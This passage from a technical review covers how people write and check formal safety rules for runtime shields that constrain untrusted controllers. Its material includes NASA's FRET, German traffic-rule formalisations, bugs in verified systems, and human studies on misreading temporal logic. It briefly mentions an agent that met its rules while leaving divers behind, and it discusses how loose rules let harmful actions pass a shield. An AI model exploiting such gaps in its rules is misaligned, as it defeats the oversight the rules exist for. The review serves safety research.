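| Designers write formulas, alone or with specialists | Can be accurate, and improves thinking about the design | Hard to learn, not automated |
| Software extracts formulas from English documents | Highly automated, easy to learn | Hard to measure whether the result is correct, complete or close to the designers' intentions |
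| Software mines the behaviour of an existing system | Automated | Needs existing code |
| Software maps all paths through a program | Automated | Hard to tell normal use from exceptions |
| Software generalises from observed runs | Finds useful rules by trying a library of fixed patterns | Depends on which runs it saw, and may find irrelevant rules |
| A "wizard" questions the designer step by step | Could draw on databases of standard components | Similar ideas failed to catch on |

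Mining, path analysis and generalising from runs all start from an existing system, so they recover what it does, including its mistakes. This is a serious drawback for runtime enforcement, because rules derived from an untrusted controller's behaviour would permit whatever it usually does. Rozier raises a related objection to Andreas Zeller's proposal to obtain specifications "for free" by combining several of these methods: the code then becomes the specification, and someone still had to decide what the code should do.

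Some rules are much easier to come by. From experience with monitors on NASA's unmanned aircraft, Rozier describes five common types of runtime rule:

- A sensor's readings stay within its operating range. A laser altimeter, for example, is unreliable above a certain height.
- Values change at a physically possible rate. If a sensor shows the aircraft falling faster than gravity allows, the sensor is wrong.
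- Related sensors agree, as three altimeters should.
- A command leads to the expected sequence of events, such as the steps of a landing.
- All components have the same view of the situation, such as which waypoint the aircraft is heading for.

Engineers can take most of these rules from manuals and physics. The manual for one magnetometer listed five possible faults, and the team wrote six temporal formulas to help diagnose them. Rules like these mostly protect the grounding. They might reveal a badly placed methane sensor if there were a second sensor to compare it with, but they do not specify what the aircraft or the pump should do.

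### From an English sentence to a formula

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is meant for engineers who would rather not write temporal logic. Users write requirements in FRETish, a restricted English in which every sentence has exactly one meaning (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*). The tool translates each sentence into temporal logic, explains it in words and diagrams, and lets the user simulate the formula to see whether it behaves as intended. Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022) place such languages between ordinary English, which is ambiguous, and logics such as linear temporal logic (LTL).

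Requirements written in ordinary English can be ambiguous. A NASA tutorial gives the example of a requirement that an autopilot shall change from the state TRANSITION to the state NOMINAL when the system is supported and the sensor data is good. According to the tutorial, this could apply at every moment when both conditions hold, or only at the moment when they become true. NASA slides credit the example to a set of challenge problems from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. According to the slides, it is also unclear whether the change must be instant or may take some time.

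To write this in LTL, let "ready" stand for "supported ∧ good". Three of the possible readings are:

- G((transition ∧ ready) → X nominal): whenever both conditions hold in TRANSITION, the autopilot is in NOMINAL at the next step.
- G((¬ready ∧ X(transition ∧ ready)) → XX nominal): the autopilot has to change only if the conditions have just become true.
- G((transition ∧ ready) → (X nominal ∨ XX nominal ∨ XXX nominal)): the autopilot has up to three steps.

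Suppose the sensor data has been good for a minute when the autopilot enters TRANSITION. Under the "every moment" reading, the autopilot must leave TRANSITION at the next step. Under the "just become true" reading, it may stay there forever, because the data was already good when it entered. An engineer who wrote the English sentence might never have thought about this case.

Two requirements in the tutorial's list also conflict with each other. One requires the autopilot to change from NOMINAL to MANEUVER when the sensor data is not good, and the other requires it to change from NOMINAL to STANDBY when the pilot is in control. If the pilot takes control just as a sensor fails, the autopilot would have to enter both states at once. A realizability check can find this conflict, but someone who knows about flying has to decide which requirement takes priority.

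Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022) connected FRET to Copilot, NASA's system for generating monitors, so FRET's output can be used directly in runtime checks. The monitors detect violations but do not block actions.

Engineers can also copy formulas from a catalogue. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, proposed such a catalogue because model checkers were spreading only slowly from research into practice. Each entry combines a pattern, such as "p never happens", with a scope, the part of a run in which it applies. For example, the mine's pump might have to stay off during an inspection:

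- G((start ∧ ¬end ∧ F end) → (¬pump U end)): the pump stays off between the start and the end of an inspection.
- G((start ∧ ¬end) → ((¬pump U end) ∨ G ¬pump)): the pump stays off from the start of an inspection until its end, if it ever ends.

If the inspector has an accident underground and never signs off, the "between" formula allows the pump to run and the "until" formula does not. Engineers who use a catalogue can at least see that both versions exist.

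The property specification patterns project's *Survey of Property Specifications* used examples of requirements requested in spring 1998 and others from the literature. By its own count, over 94 per cent of more than 600 examples fitted a pattern. These were requirements that people had already thought of and mostly managed to express, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many real requirements fit no pattern. Rozier adds that the patterns do not combine well and that the formulas often disagree with their informal definitions. Later researchers fixed some of this by using automata (diagrams of states and transitions) instead of formulas, which practitioners find less natural and which are harder to check for errors.

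### One traffic rule, worked through

Road traffic is a useful test because the rules already exist and have the force of law. But Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues point out in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* that the law uses vague concepts such as "safe distance", while a car's computer works with positions, speeds and accelerations. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, think the vagueness has a purpose, because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence. To formalise rules for German motorways, they collected the legal sources, restated each rule precisely in plain language, defined the predicates it needs, and combined these into a formula.

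Section 4(1) of the German Road Traffic Regulation generally requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front that they can stop even if it brakes suddenly. In the restated version, the car must keep enough distance to avoid a collision even if one or several vehicles ahead in its lane suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too small, the car must restore the distance within a set time.

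The formula uses metric temporal logic, which adds time bounds to the usual operators and can also refer to the past. O[0,3] means "at some moment in the last three seconds", and P means "at the previous step". With slightly simplified names, the rule is:

G((same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3](cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in)) → safe_distance)

The expression "cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in" is true at the moment a cut-in begins. The formula therefore requires a safe distance to every vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle started to cut in during the last three seconds. During those three seconds, the car could close the gap further without breaking this rule.

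Safe distance is the difference between the two stopping distances, plus the distance that the car travels before it reacts:

d = v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + v·t

Here v and w are the speeds of the car and the vehicle in front, a and b are their maximum decelerations, and t is the reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues set a to 10 m/s², b to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the safe distance is 65.2 − 62.1 + 10.8, or about 14 metres. The half-the-speedometer rule gives 65 metres.

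The result depends heavily on the constants. With a reaction time of one second, which would be more realistic for a person, it is about 39 metres. If the car can brake at only 8 m/s² while the vehicle in front can still brake at 10.5 m/s², it is about 30 metres. All of these versions faithfully formalise the same sentence in the law.

Maierhofer and colleagues are computer scientists at the Technical University of Munich, and the car maker BMW paid for part of the work. They consulted lawyers, and the plain-language version exists so that lawyers can check it. But that version mentions only a "safe distance" and a "predefined time". The numbers appear later, in a table of "user-defined parameters" that cites no legal source, so a lawyer could approve the sentence without seeing the 0.3 seconds. The formula also drops the words "as a rule", since it begins with G ("always") and makes an exception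 only for cut-ins.

Other rules contain similar choices. Drivers in congestion or slow-moving traffic have to leave a lane free for emergency vehicles, and the table defines both situations as having at least three slow vehicles ahead in the same lane. A car behind only two slow vehicles would have no such duty.

Maierhofer and colleagues then tested the rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from drone footage of German motorways. Only 63 per cent kept the safe distance throughout the few seconds of recording, 78 per cent obeyed the speed rules, and 37 per cent obeyed all the rules tested. Three rules had 100 per cent compliance, but only because no vehicle stopped, turned round or got into congestion. The recordings do not show whether the violations of the other rules reflect bad driving or a formula that is stricter than the law.

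German traffic law has no single formal version. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) produced their own set of rules for dual carriageways in LTL. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff extended the Munich approach to intersections, and again had to make ambiguous rules concrete before formalising them. A manufacturer that picks one of these sets also adopts the researchers' interpretation of the law.

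### Ranking rules that conflict

Traffic rules sometimes conflict. A car may have to cross a solid line to avoid a child, and a specification that joins both rules with "and" gives no guidance when the car can't satisfy both. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a solution in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification Using Rulebooks*. A rulebook scores how badly every possible run violates each rule, and ranks the rules by importance. One run is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a more important rule on which it does better. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) places rulebooks in a line of work on "least violating" control, in which the planner relaxes less important rules when it has to.

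The hot-water tank with the stronger inflow overflows if "protect the valve" ranks above "do not overflow". The opposite ranking lets the valve close early, which prevents the overflow.

People therefore have to specify a ranking as well, and they can get it wrong. Following this ranking literally would mean accepting any amount of wear on the valve to avoid spilling a spoonful of water. Censi and colleagues also allow rules to remain unranked relative to each other, which is more accurate where people disagree, but the car still has to choose an action when two such rules conflict.

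### Rules that researchers write for their own tests

Traffic researchers at least start from a text that somebody else wrote. Most shielding researchers write the rules themselves, for a test environment that they also chose or built. For instance, Alshiekh and colleagues wrote the four formulas for their own water tank, and Corsi and colleagues decided what their simulated robot had to avoid. In *Specification Engineering*, the report of a September 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Chechik, Kang and colleagues describe a similar habit in software engineering. Researchers have put much work into tools that take specifications as input, and they typically assume that a software engineer, perhaps with little training, has already written one.

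This is reasonable if the aim is to test an algorithm. Given correct rules, such experiments show whether the shield enforces them, how fast it runs and how much reward the agent loses. But a simulator's developer knows its state variables and exactly what counts as failure, which makes writing the rules far easier than it would be for a mine or a hospital. We therefore can't learn from these experiments how often other people would get the rules wrong, or how long they would need to write them.

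The scores have the same limitation, because success usually means the agent followed the rules, as with the submarine that left divers behind in *Seaquest*. A more informative experiment would have one group write the rules from a description of the system and a second group independently decide which outcomes are harmful. The researchers could then count the harmful outcomes that the shield allowed.

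### Faults in verified systems

Distributed software comes closer to such a test, because outside researchers looked for bugs in formally verified systems. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers. Each came with a machine-checked proof that its core satisfied a formal specification. The researchers read the code and documentation, tested the programs with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

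| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | No rule against carrying out a repeated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries installed, the tool could accept incorrect programs |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | The server assumed that every request arrives in one piece |

Fonseca and colleagues traced all 16 bugs to mistaken assumptions. They spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for errors in the protocols, the procedures the computers use to reach agreement, but found none. Mature unverified systems have many such errors, so the proofs clearly helped.

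The 11 bugs in the connecting code resemble false environment assumptions in a shield. For example, the verified part of Chapar assumed a reliable network, but the connecting code sent data in a way that could lose or duplicate messages. Verdi deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between destroyed data. Nine of the 11 bugs could make a server crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in its connecting code.

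The two specification bugs had no visible effect, as one would expect when a rule is missing. IronFleet's program recognised repeated requests, but it still passed verification after the researchers changed seven lines to switch this off. A client that sent "add one" twice because of a network fault could then have had it counted twice. The developers replied that they had known about this, and that their understanding of the correctness property did not include recognising repeated requests. They added a comment to the code. Whether this was a bug or a disagreement about a definition, a user could easily have expected a guarantee that did not exist.

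The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. The test was supposed to check that a user who can see the message "photo uploaded" can also see the photo. Instead, it checked for the message again, so it could never fail. Non-triviality checking is meant to catch this type of error.

One can't conclude from three research prototypes that an eighth of all faults lie in specifications, especially since a missing rule is harder to find than a crash. The method that exposed IronFleet's gap may be more useful than the count. Fonseca and colleagues turned it into a tool that automatically disables parts of a program and checks whether the proof still succeeds. An engineer could test a shield in a similar way, by proposing actions that everyone considers harmful and seeing which ones get through.

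Writing about Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, Antithesis argues in *finding bugs in raft implementations* that a formal specification prevents a great many bugs but is rarely complete, and that running code is only as sound as its programmers' assumptions. Antithesis sells software testing, so it benefits if readers agree.

A well-known aircraft accident shows the same problem in a system much like a runtime enforcer. Airliners have an interlock that blocks reverse thrust in the air. In simplified form, the requirement was "blocked if and only if airborne", but the software's rule was "blocked if and only if the wheels are not turning". The two are equivalent as long as the wheels always turn on the ground. When an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993, its wheels at first slid on the water without turning. The interlock followed its rule and delayed the braking systems,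 and the aircraft overran the runway.

### What practitioners say now

Specialists at the Dagstuhl seminar could not agree on what a specification is. Chechik and colleagues report that some participants meant a description of a program's expected behaviour, while others would have counted almost any software document, including the code. The participants instead discussed the properties of a specification, such as whether it is formal or readable, but they found no shared definition of a good one either. Checking a specification against reality can be a large part of the work. Pamela Zave reported that 62 per cent of the code in her formal model of network architecture was there only to validate the model.

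Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin presented preliminary results on whether AI systems can do this work. His team gave people and AI agents the same task of designing adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The agents produced well-formed documents, but they fixed details too early, lost track of context and let errors in meaning spread from one step to the next. He called their output "specifictions". The people kept reformulating the problem until its meaning was stable, and only then formalised it. The summary of the talk gives no numbers, so the size of the difference is unclear.

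Seminar participants who discussed language models wanted to use them to draft and explain specifications and to offer several readings of an ambiguous requirement. They firmly rejected using language models for verification. Another working group was more open to using them as judges where no conventional test exists. A third group advised against letting non-experts model a domain with a language model's help, because non-experts can't tell whether the output is right.

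*Specifications Don't Exist*, from Galois, a company that sells formal-methods work, argues that for most systems, nobody could write a precise and coherent specification even if they tried. When Galois asks clients for a specification, it may get two slides or a 7,000-page document. When Galois finds that the system contradicts the document, clients often reply that the difference doesn't matter or that they changed that part months ago.

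Its main example is the PDF file format, which has a maintained standard and many working programs. Galois spent several years formalising it for DARPA, the US military's research agency. But PDF readers try to open faulty files, and each repairs them in its own way. Most files in a large collection were neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. The finished specification did not describe what existing readers do or what they should do.

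Galois has an interest in convincing clients that specification is difficult and needs experts, but it also admits that a project of several years fell short, which is unlikely to attract clients. Its argument applies mainly to complete specifications. A shield needs only a few rules, and Galois accepts that narrow guarantees can work, such as the Rust programming language's guarantee against memory errors. Galois also thinks compilers and cryptographic libraries have natural specifications. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, it expects engineers to verify these quickly and then get stuck on everything else.

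Yoav Hollander, the founder of Foretellix, which sells tools for testing autonomous vehicles, worries more about narrow rules. *Spec bugs* (Hollander, 2025) defines a spec bug as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". In one of its examples, a delivery robot stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Probably nobody had considered that a robot could be dangerous when doing nothing. This is a problem for runtime enforcement because stopping is the obvious fallback when a shield blocks a robot's other actions.

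Hollander calls spec bugs "perhaps the biggest killer" in AI-based autonomy, but he gives examples rather than a count. He thinks the problem is growing because developers of end-to-end learned driving systems often start with almost no specification beyond imitating good human drivers, then add checks as they find problems. He proposes running huge numbers of simulated scenarios that mix unusual conditions, which is what Foretellix sells. Someone still has to look at the results and recognise that a stationary robot is a problem. He reports that the engineers who do this prefer readable scenarios to LTL formulas or prompts.

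## Experiments on people: how well they write and check formal rules

A person usually has to approve a formal specification, whoever drafted it and whether it governs software agents or cars. The reviewer should catch errors that automatic checks cannot, such as the mine rules with "pump" and "¬pump" exchanged. A few research groups have tested how well people do this, mostly with small puzzles about coloured lights and grid worlds. Even people trained in logic make many mistakes.

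### Translating to and from temporal logic

At a talk on robot planning, the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor most of the audience noticed. Two researchers who did notice wondered how common such mistakes were, and later wrote *Little Tricky Logic* with colleagues (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022). The paper tests three skills separately: translating a formula into English, as a reviewer does; translating English into a formula, as an author does; and deciding whether a given run satisfies a given formula, which checks whether people know what the operators mean.

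The study had four rounds between 2020 and 2022. First, 90 students on a logic course answered translation questions and wrote new ones for each other, so the researchers did not have to rely on experts' guesses about what learners find hard. The most revealing questions went to 57 students on the next year's course and to 29 researchers, most of them in formal methods. Finally, 11 students reasoned aloud as they answered, which helped distinguish careless slips from misconceptions. After the first round, all questions concerned a panel with red, green and blue lights or a toy locomotive.

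| Misconception | Example | What the formula means |
|---|---|---|
| "Always" goes without saying | red → X green, for "whenever red is on, green is on at the next step" | The rule applies only to the first state. The correct formula is G(red → X green) |
| "Until" allows endless waiting | red U green, read as true even if green never comes on | Green has to come on at some point |
| "Until" switches the first light off | red U green, read as "red goes off when green comes on" | Red may stay on |
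| "And" means "and then" | red ∧ green, for "red and then green" | Both lights are on together. The correct formula is red ∧ X green |
| "Eventually" picks out the first time | F(red ∧ X G ¬red), for "red is on in exactly one state" | Red may flash many times before it goes off for good. The correct formula is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red) |

When people wrote formulas, their most common error was leaving out "always" (G). This is about the worst error to make in a specification for a shield. If an engineer writes methane → X ¬pump without the G, the shield applies the rule only at the first step and then lets the pump run no matter how much methane is present. The log doesn't show this mistake, just as it doesn't show a missing rule.

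Half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who reasoned aloud, thought that "until" allows endless waiting. That error is easier to discover. The formula ¬pump U inspected also requires the inspection to take place, and the pump's controller cannot make that happen, so a realizability check would fail.

The "eventually" error appeared in four of the researchers' answers, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. People also added operators they did not need, as in (G red) U ¬red. This formula means the same as ¬red, since it is true exactly when red is off at the start. *Little Tricky Logic* mistakenly describes it as unsatisfiable.

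### How often people get formulas wrong

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, repeated the exercise with other groups. Some of the new questions were about a variant of LTL for runs that end. The first three rows below come from *Little Tricky Logic* and the rest from the newer paper.

| Group | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
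|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 22 students on a temporal-logic course, 2023 | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on the same course, 2024 | 16% | 25% |
| 24 respondents from a temporal-logic symposium and their colleagues | 20% | 34% |
| 31 embedded-systems students before any lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
| 24 embedded-systems students after one lecture | 39% | 63% |

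The questions differed between groups, so small differences between rows mean little. But every group did worse at writing formulas than at reading them, and deciding whether a run satisfies a formula was easier still. On this last task, *Little Tricky Logic* traced 64 of 513 answers from 57 students to a misconception, and only 4 of 116 answers from researchers. People therefore seem to know roughly what the operators mean but have trouble combining them to express an idea.

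Some of the errors came from ambiguous English. In the round with 57 students, 18 of the formulas correctly expressed a reading of the question that the researchers had not intended. For instance, "Blue will turn on" may or may not imply that blue is off now. Counting those answers as correct would lower the students' error rate for writing formulas from 47 to about 41 per cent, but such a formula would still be wrong if the client meant the other reading.

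The notation caused errors too. The students used Electrum, a modelling language whose "next" operator was called "after". Some wrote "Red after (not Red)", as one might in English. Electrum treated the space between two terms as "and", so it accepted the formula but gave it a different meaning from the one intended. After the researchers reported this, the board that oversees the related Alloy language agreed to change the rule about spaces.

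Participants had no software to test their formulas, though an engineer normally would. Greenman and colleagues reply that testing does not catch everything, because a program and its formula can contain the same mistake. Training may help more. The 2023 temporal-logic students got 92 per cent of their answers right on the *Little Tricky Logic* questionnaire, which they took as homework after a lecture. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes an LTL tutor based on the misconceptions.

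### Judging whether every plan is acceptable

A reviewer must read a formula correctly and also judge whether every behaviour it allows is acceptable. Synthesis algorithms rely on this being true but do not check it. Formal-methods researchers often claim that their specifications are easy for people to interpret. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, none of which had tested it on anyone but their own authors.

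Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, and showed them a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the red players, who stood still. With each map came an STL specification that limited where the blue players could be at what time. Participants had three possible answers:

- the specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins;
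- it is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- it is invalid, because some plans that satisfy it lose.

Suppose, in a simplified version, that the flag is at (9, 9), a red player is at (5, 5), and the specification is F[0,30](x = 9 ∧ y = 9). This specification is invalid because a route straight through the red player satisfies it. A route that goes around the red player and reaches the flag in time also satisfies it, and is easy to imagine. A reviewer who stops after finding one such route will approve the specification, and Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants did this.

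Each participant judged 30 cases and earned more for each correct answer. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33 per cent. But half of the specifications were valid, so approving all of them unread would give about 50 per cent, which is higher than the average participant's score.

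Participants preferred English, but putting the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher (the rank correlation was 0.28), but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a project manager would learn very little by asking such a reviewer how sure they are.

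### Approval bias

Participants tended to approve specifications whether or not they were valid. More often than not, they judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged those that let the blue team lose. Both effects were large (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the *Little Tricky Logic* answers about single runs and found signs of the same bias, since people had more trouble recognising that a run violated a formula than that it satisfied one.

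Approving a bad specification is a much more serious error than rejecting a good one. A rejected specification gets another look, which delays the project by a few days, but a fault in an approved one may go unnoticed until there is an accident.

A biased review can achieve little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 10 out of 100 specifications have a serious fault, and that reviewers approve 80 per cent of the good ones and 60 per cent of the faulty ones. They then approve 72 good specifications and 6 faulty ones, and send back 18 good ones. About 8 per cent of the approved specifications are faulty, compared with 10 per cent before the review. The reviewers' overall accuracy is 76 per cent, far better than in the experiment, but they catch only 40 per cent of the faulty specifications, and for safety that share matters much more than accuracy.

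### Practice and feedback

Three obvious remedies are to make reviewers work through examples, give them feedback and give them more time. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested all three together on 55 people, using a similar game. Each participant judged ten specifications, this time with only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

A control group answered without having to draw routes on the map. To call a specification valid, two other groups had to draw three routes that satisfied it and won. To call it invalid, they had to draw one route that satisfied it and lost. For one of these two groups, software checked every route against the specification and rejected those that broke it.

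| Group | Mean accuracy | Average time | Participants who gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes | 4 of 17 |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes | 3 of 18 |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes | 1 of 16 |

The figures for accuracy and time leave out the people who gave up and four participants who thought aloud. The differences in accuracy were not significant, but participants who drew routes took about twice as long. With 13 to 15 people left in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also lasted a single session, whereas most successful studies of this teaching method ran for a semester or more. Still, a five-point improvement would not make these reviewers safe to rely on.

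The rise in the overall mean from 45 per cent to 65 per cent overstates the improvement, because a random guess is right half the time with two possible answers but only a third of the time with three. If we assume that people either know the answer or guess at random, participants knew about 18 per cent of the answers in the first experiment and 30 per cent in the second. This model is crude, particularly for people who lean towards approval.

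Accuracy in the second experiment did not depend significantly on whether a specification was valid, so the approval bias did not clearly reappear. The drawings suggest why people approved invalid specifications. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They had understood the formula well enough to follow it, drawn three winning routes, and concluded that all routes win. Three winning routes are very weak evidence that a specification is valid, because a single losing route makes it invalid.

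One participant had a better method: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." The algorithm behind a shield treats an untrusted controller the same way. Hurley and colleagues suggest trying reviewers who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers. They also suggest having software search for runs that barely satisfy the specification and show them to the reviewer. The study provides no experimental support for either idea, but both address the mistake people made.

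### Summaries of what a policy allows

Software can also help by working out everything a set of rules permits and presenting it in a readable form. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, do this for access-control policies, which specify who may do what with data in a cloud service. The service enforces the policy on every request. Even a short policy can be hard to read because its allow and deny statements interact.

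Their tool, PolicySummarizer, works in four steps:

1. It translates the policy into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the requests the policy allows.
2. It derives from the automaton an exact pattern for the paths of all accessible files. In one small example, this pattern has more than 4,000 characters.
3. A language model simplifies the pattern. In the example, the result fits on one line and describes two folders, one of music files and one of lyrics.
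4. The tool compares the two patterns by dividing the number of paths that fit both by the number that fit at least one. If the result is below a threshold set by the user, the tool shows the exact pattern instead.

The last step is necessary because, for 27 of 546 Amazon policies, even the best of the language model's five attempts had almost no overlap with the exact pattern. For 497 policies, the best attempt matched the pattern perfectly.

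Vatsa and colleagues tested the tool on 41 graduate students and software engineers, who reported moderate experience with Amazon's cloud. In an audit task, participants examined a policy in which several restrictive statements distracted from one that opened all storage folders. In a change-review task, they compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same requests. They did each task first with the raw policy text and then with the tool.

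| Sub-task | Correct with raw text | Correct with summary |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy opens | 61% | 100% |
| Name one exposed path outside the reports folder | 71% | 85% |
| List the paths that the change added (none) | 44% | 95% |
| List the paths that the change removed (none) | 39% | 93% |

Everyone saw the raw text first, so some of the improvement could come from a second look. To estimate this effect, Vatsa and colleagues assumed that practice explained all of the improvement in naming an exposed path, where half of the people who had failed at first succeeded on the second attempt. If practice helped at the same rate on the hardest sub-task, it would raise the success rate from 39 to about 70 per cent, well short of the 93 per cent reached with the summaries. The assumption that practice helps equally on all sub-tasks is a guess, but the summaries almost certainly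 helped.

The rise from 39 to 93 per cent is the most striking result, but the audit task is more relevant to safety. The rise came on a sub-task where the right answer was "none", so participants who failed had reported changes that did not exist. These false alarms are the opposite of approval bias. In the audit task, which is closer to the dangerous case, 39 per cent of participants working from the raw text did not see everything the policy opened.

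The tool's guarantee covers which files are accessible, but not who may access them or under what conditions, and it applies only to paths up to a certain length (100 characters for Amazon policies). With a threshold of 1, the summary agrees exactly with the policy within those limits. Any lower threshold is risky because a folder that allows any file name accounts for more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible paths, so a summary could omit one exposed payroll file and still score 0.999 or better. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1 where security is critical.

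Similar aids exist for temporal logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has language models explain which part of a formula expresses which part of a requirement, and also discusses ltl2timeline, a program that draws formulas as timelines. The translation tool nl2spec shows users a formula for each part of their sentence. An explanation by the model that wrote the formula may repeat the misreading that led to it. A timeline avoids this because the program draws it from the formula alone.

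Even a perfect summary shows the reviewer only what the rules permit, but someone reviewing a real policy also has to know what the organisation wants. Participants in the cloud experiment did not have to decide whether anyone should have access to a file, and the researchers could grade every answer by calculation.

### Reviewers at work

None of these experiments tested practising safety engineers on a system they knew. The participants were mainly students, researchers, software engineers and members of the public, and they worked on short formulas. An engineer who has worked on mine pumps for years might notice at once that a rule about methane lacks "always", because the rule would have absurd consequences without it. But real specifications are longer, and what people want from a pump or a car is much less clear than what counts as winning a game. We therefore can't use the 45 or 65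 per cent figures to predict how well a real safety review would work.

The experiments also tested people one at a time, while companies often use several reviewers. If each reviewer misses 60 per cent of faults and their errors are independent, three reviewers together miss only 22 per cent. But reviewers who learned from the same books and courses are likely to share misconceptions. Nine of the 11 students who reasoned aloud thought that "until" allows endless waiting. If three of those 11 students were picked at random, all three would hold this belief about half the time.

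## Benchmarks: translating single sentences into temporal logic

Because even trained people make so many mistakes with temporal operators, researchers have long tried to get software to write the formulas. Machine translation of natural language into a formal language is called autoformalization, and most tests of it use one sentence at a time. In the simplest tests, the propositions already have names, as in "whenever a holds, b holds at the next step". The program only has to find the logical structure, without considering sensors or what a stands for. Even so, published scores range from under 3 per cent to over 99 per cent, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests rather than between the programs.

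### What the scores count

Syntactic validity is the share of outputs that a parser accepts as formulas. It does not measure whether a translation is correct, since a parser accepts both G(a → b) and G(b → a) even when only one of them matches the sentence.

Exact match compares the output with a reference formula symbol by symbol, usually after standardizing spacing and capitalization. It rejects correct answers that are written differently from the reference. For the mine pump, it would reject ¬F(methane ∧ X pump) if the reference were G(methane → X ¬pump), even though the two formulas mean the same thing.

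Two formulas are semantically equivalent if they allow exactly the same behaviours. A program can test this by looking for a run that satisfies the output formula but not the reference, and for one that satisfies the reference but not the output. If it finds neither, the formulas are equivalent. If it finds only the first, the output is too lax, and if it finds only the second, the output is too strict. This distinction would be useful because a lax rule is much harder to notice than a strict one, but the main scores in the studies below count both as errors.

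Exact match and semantic equivalence both compare a translation with a reference formula that a person wrote, so if the reference is wrong, a correct translation counts as a mistake.

Some tests give the model several attempts. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k outputs is correct. If two out of five outputs are correct, pass@1 is 40 per cent, pass@3 is 90 per cent and pass@5 is 100 per cent. The higher figures are useful only to someone who can pick out the correct formula from the outputs. The paper also measures self-consistency, the share of pairs of outputs that agree, but a model that makes the same mistake five times gets a perfect score.

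### How far "always" reaches

Consider the sentence "Globally, if a holds then c is true until b". It could become either of these formulas:

- G(a → (c U b)): at every step where a holds, c holds from then on until b does.
- (G a) → (c U b): if a holds at every step forever, then c holds from the start until b does.

Suppose a holds only at step 1, and b and c never hold. This run breaks the rule at step 1, because a holds there but neither b nor c does. It still satisfies the second formula, because a does not hold at every step, so the left-hand side of the implication is false. Every run that satisfies the first formula also satisfies the second, so using the second in place of the first always makes the rule too lax.

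A safety rule for a mine might be "whenever there is methane, the alarm sounds until the fan starts". If the temporal logic translation had its brackets in the wrong place, a single moment without methane would permanently cancel the rule. The formula would still parse and pass a satisfiability check.

The sentence about a, b and c is a worked example from the instructions that *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) gives its language model. The March 2023 version translates it as "G a -> c U b", without brackets, so the meaning depends on the parser's precedence rules, which work like the rule that multiplication comes before addition. Temporal-logic tools differ in such details, so *A Standard Grammar for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (Favorito, 2020) proposed a common notation. The revised draft (Favorito, 2021) makes G bind more tightly than U, and U more tightly than the arrow.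 Under these rules, the string means (G a) → (c U b), which is the wrong formula.

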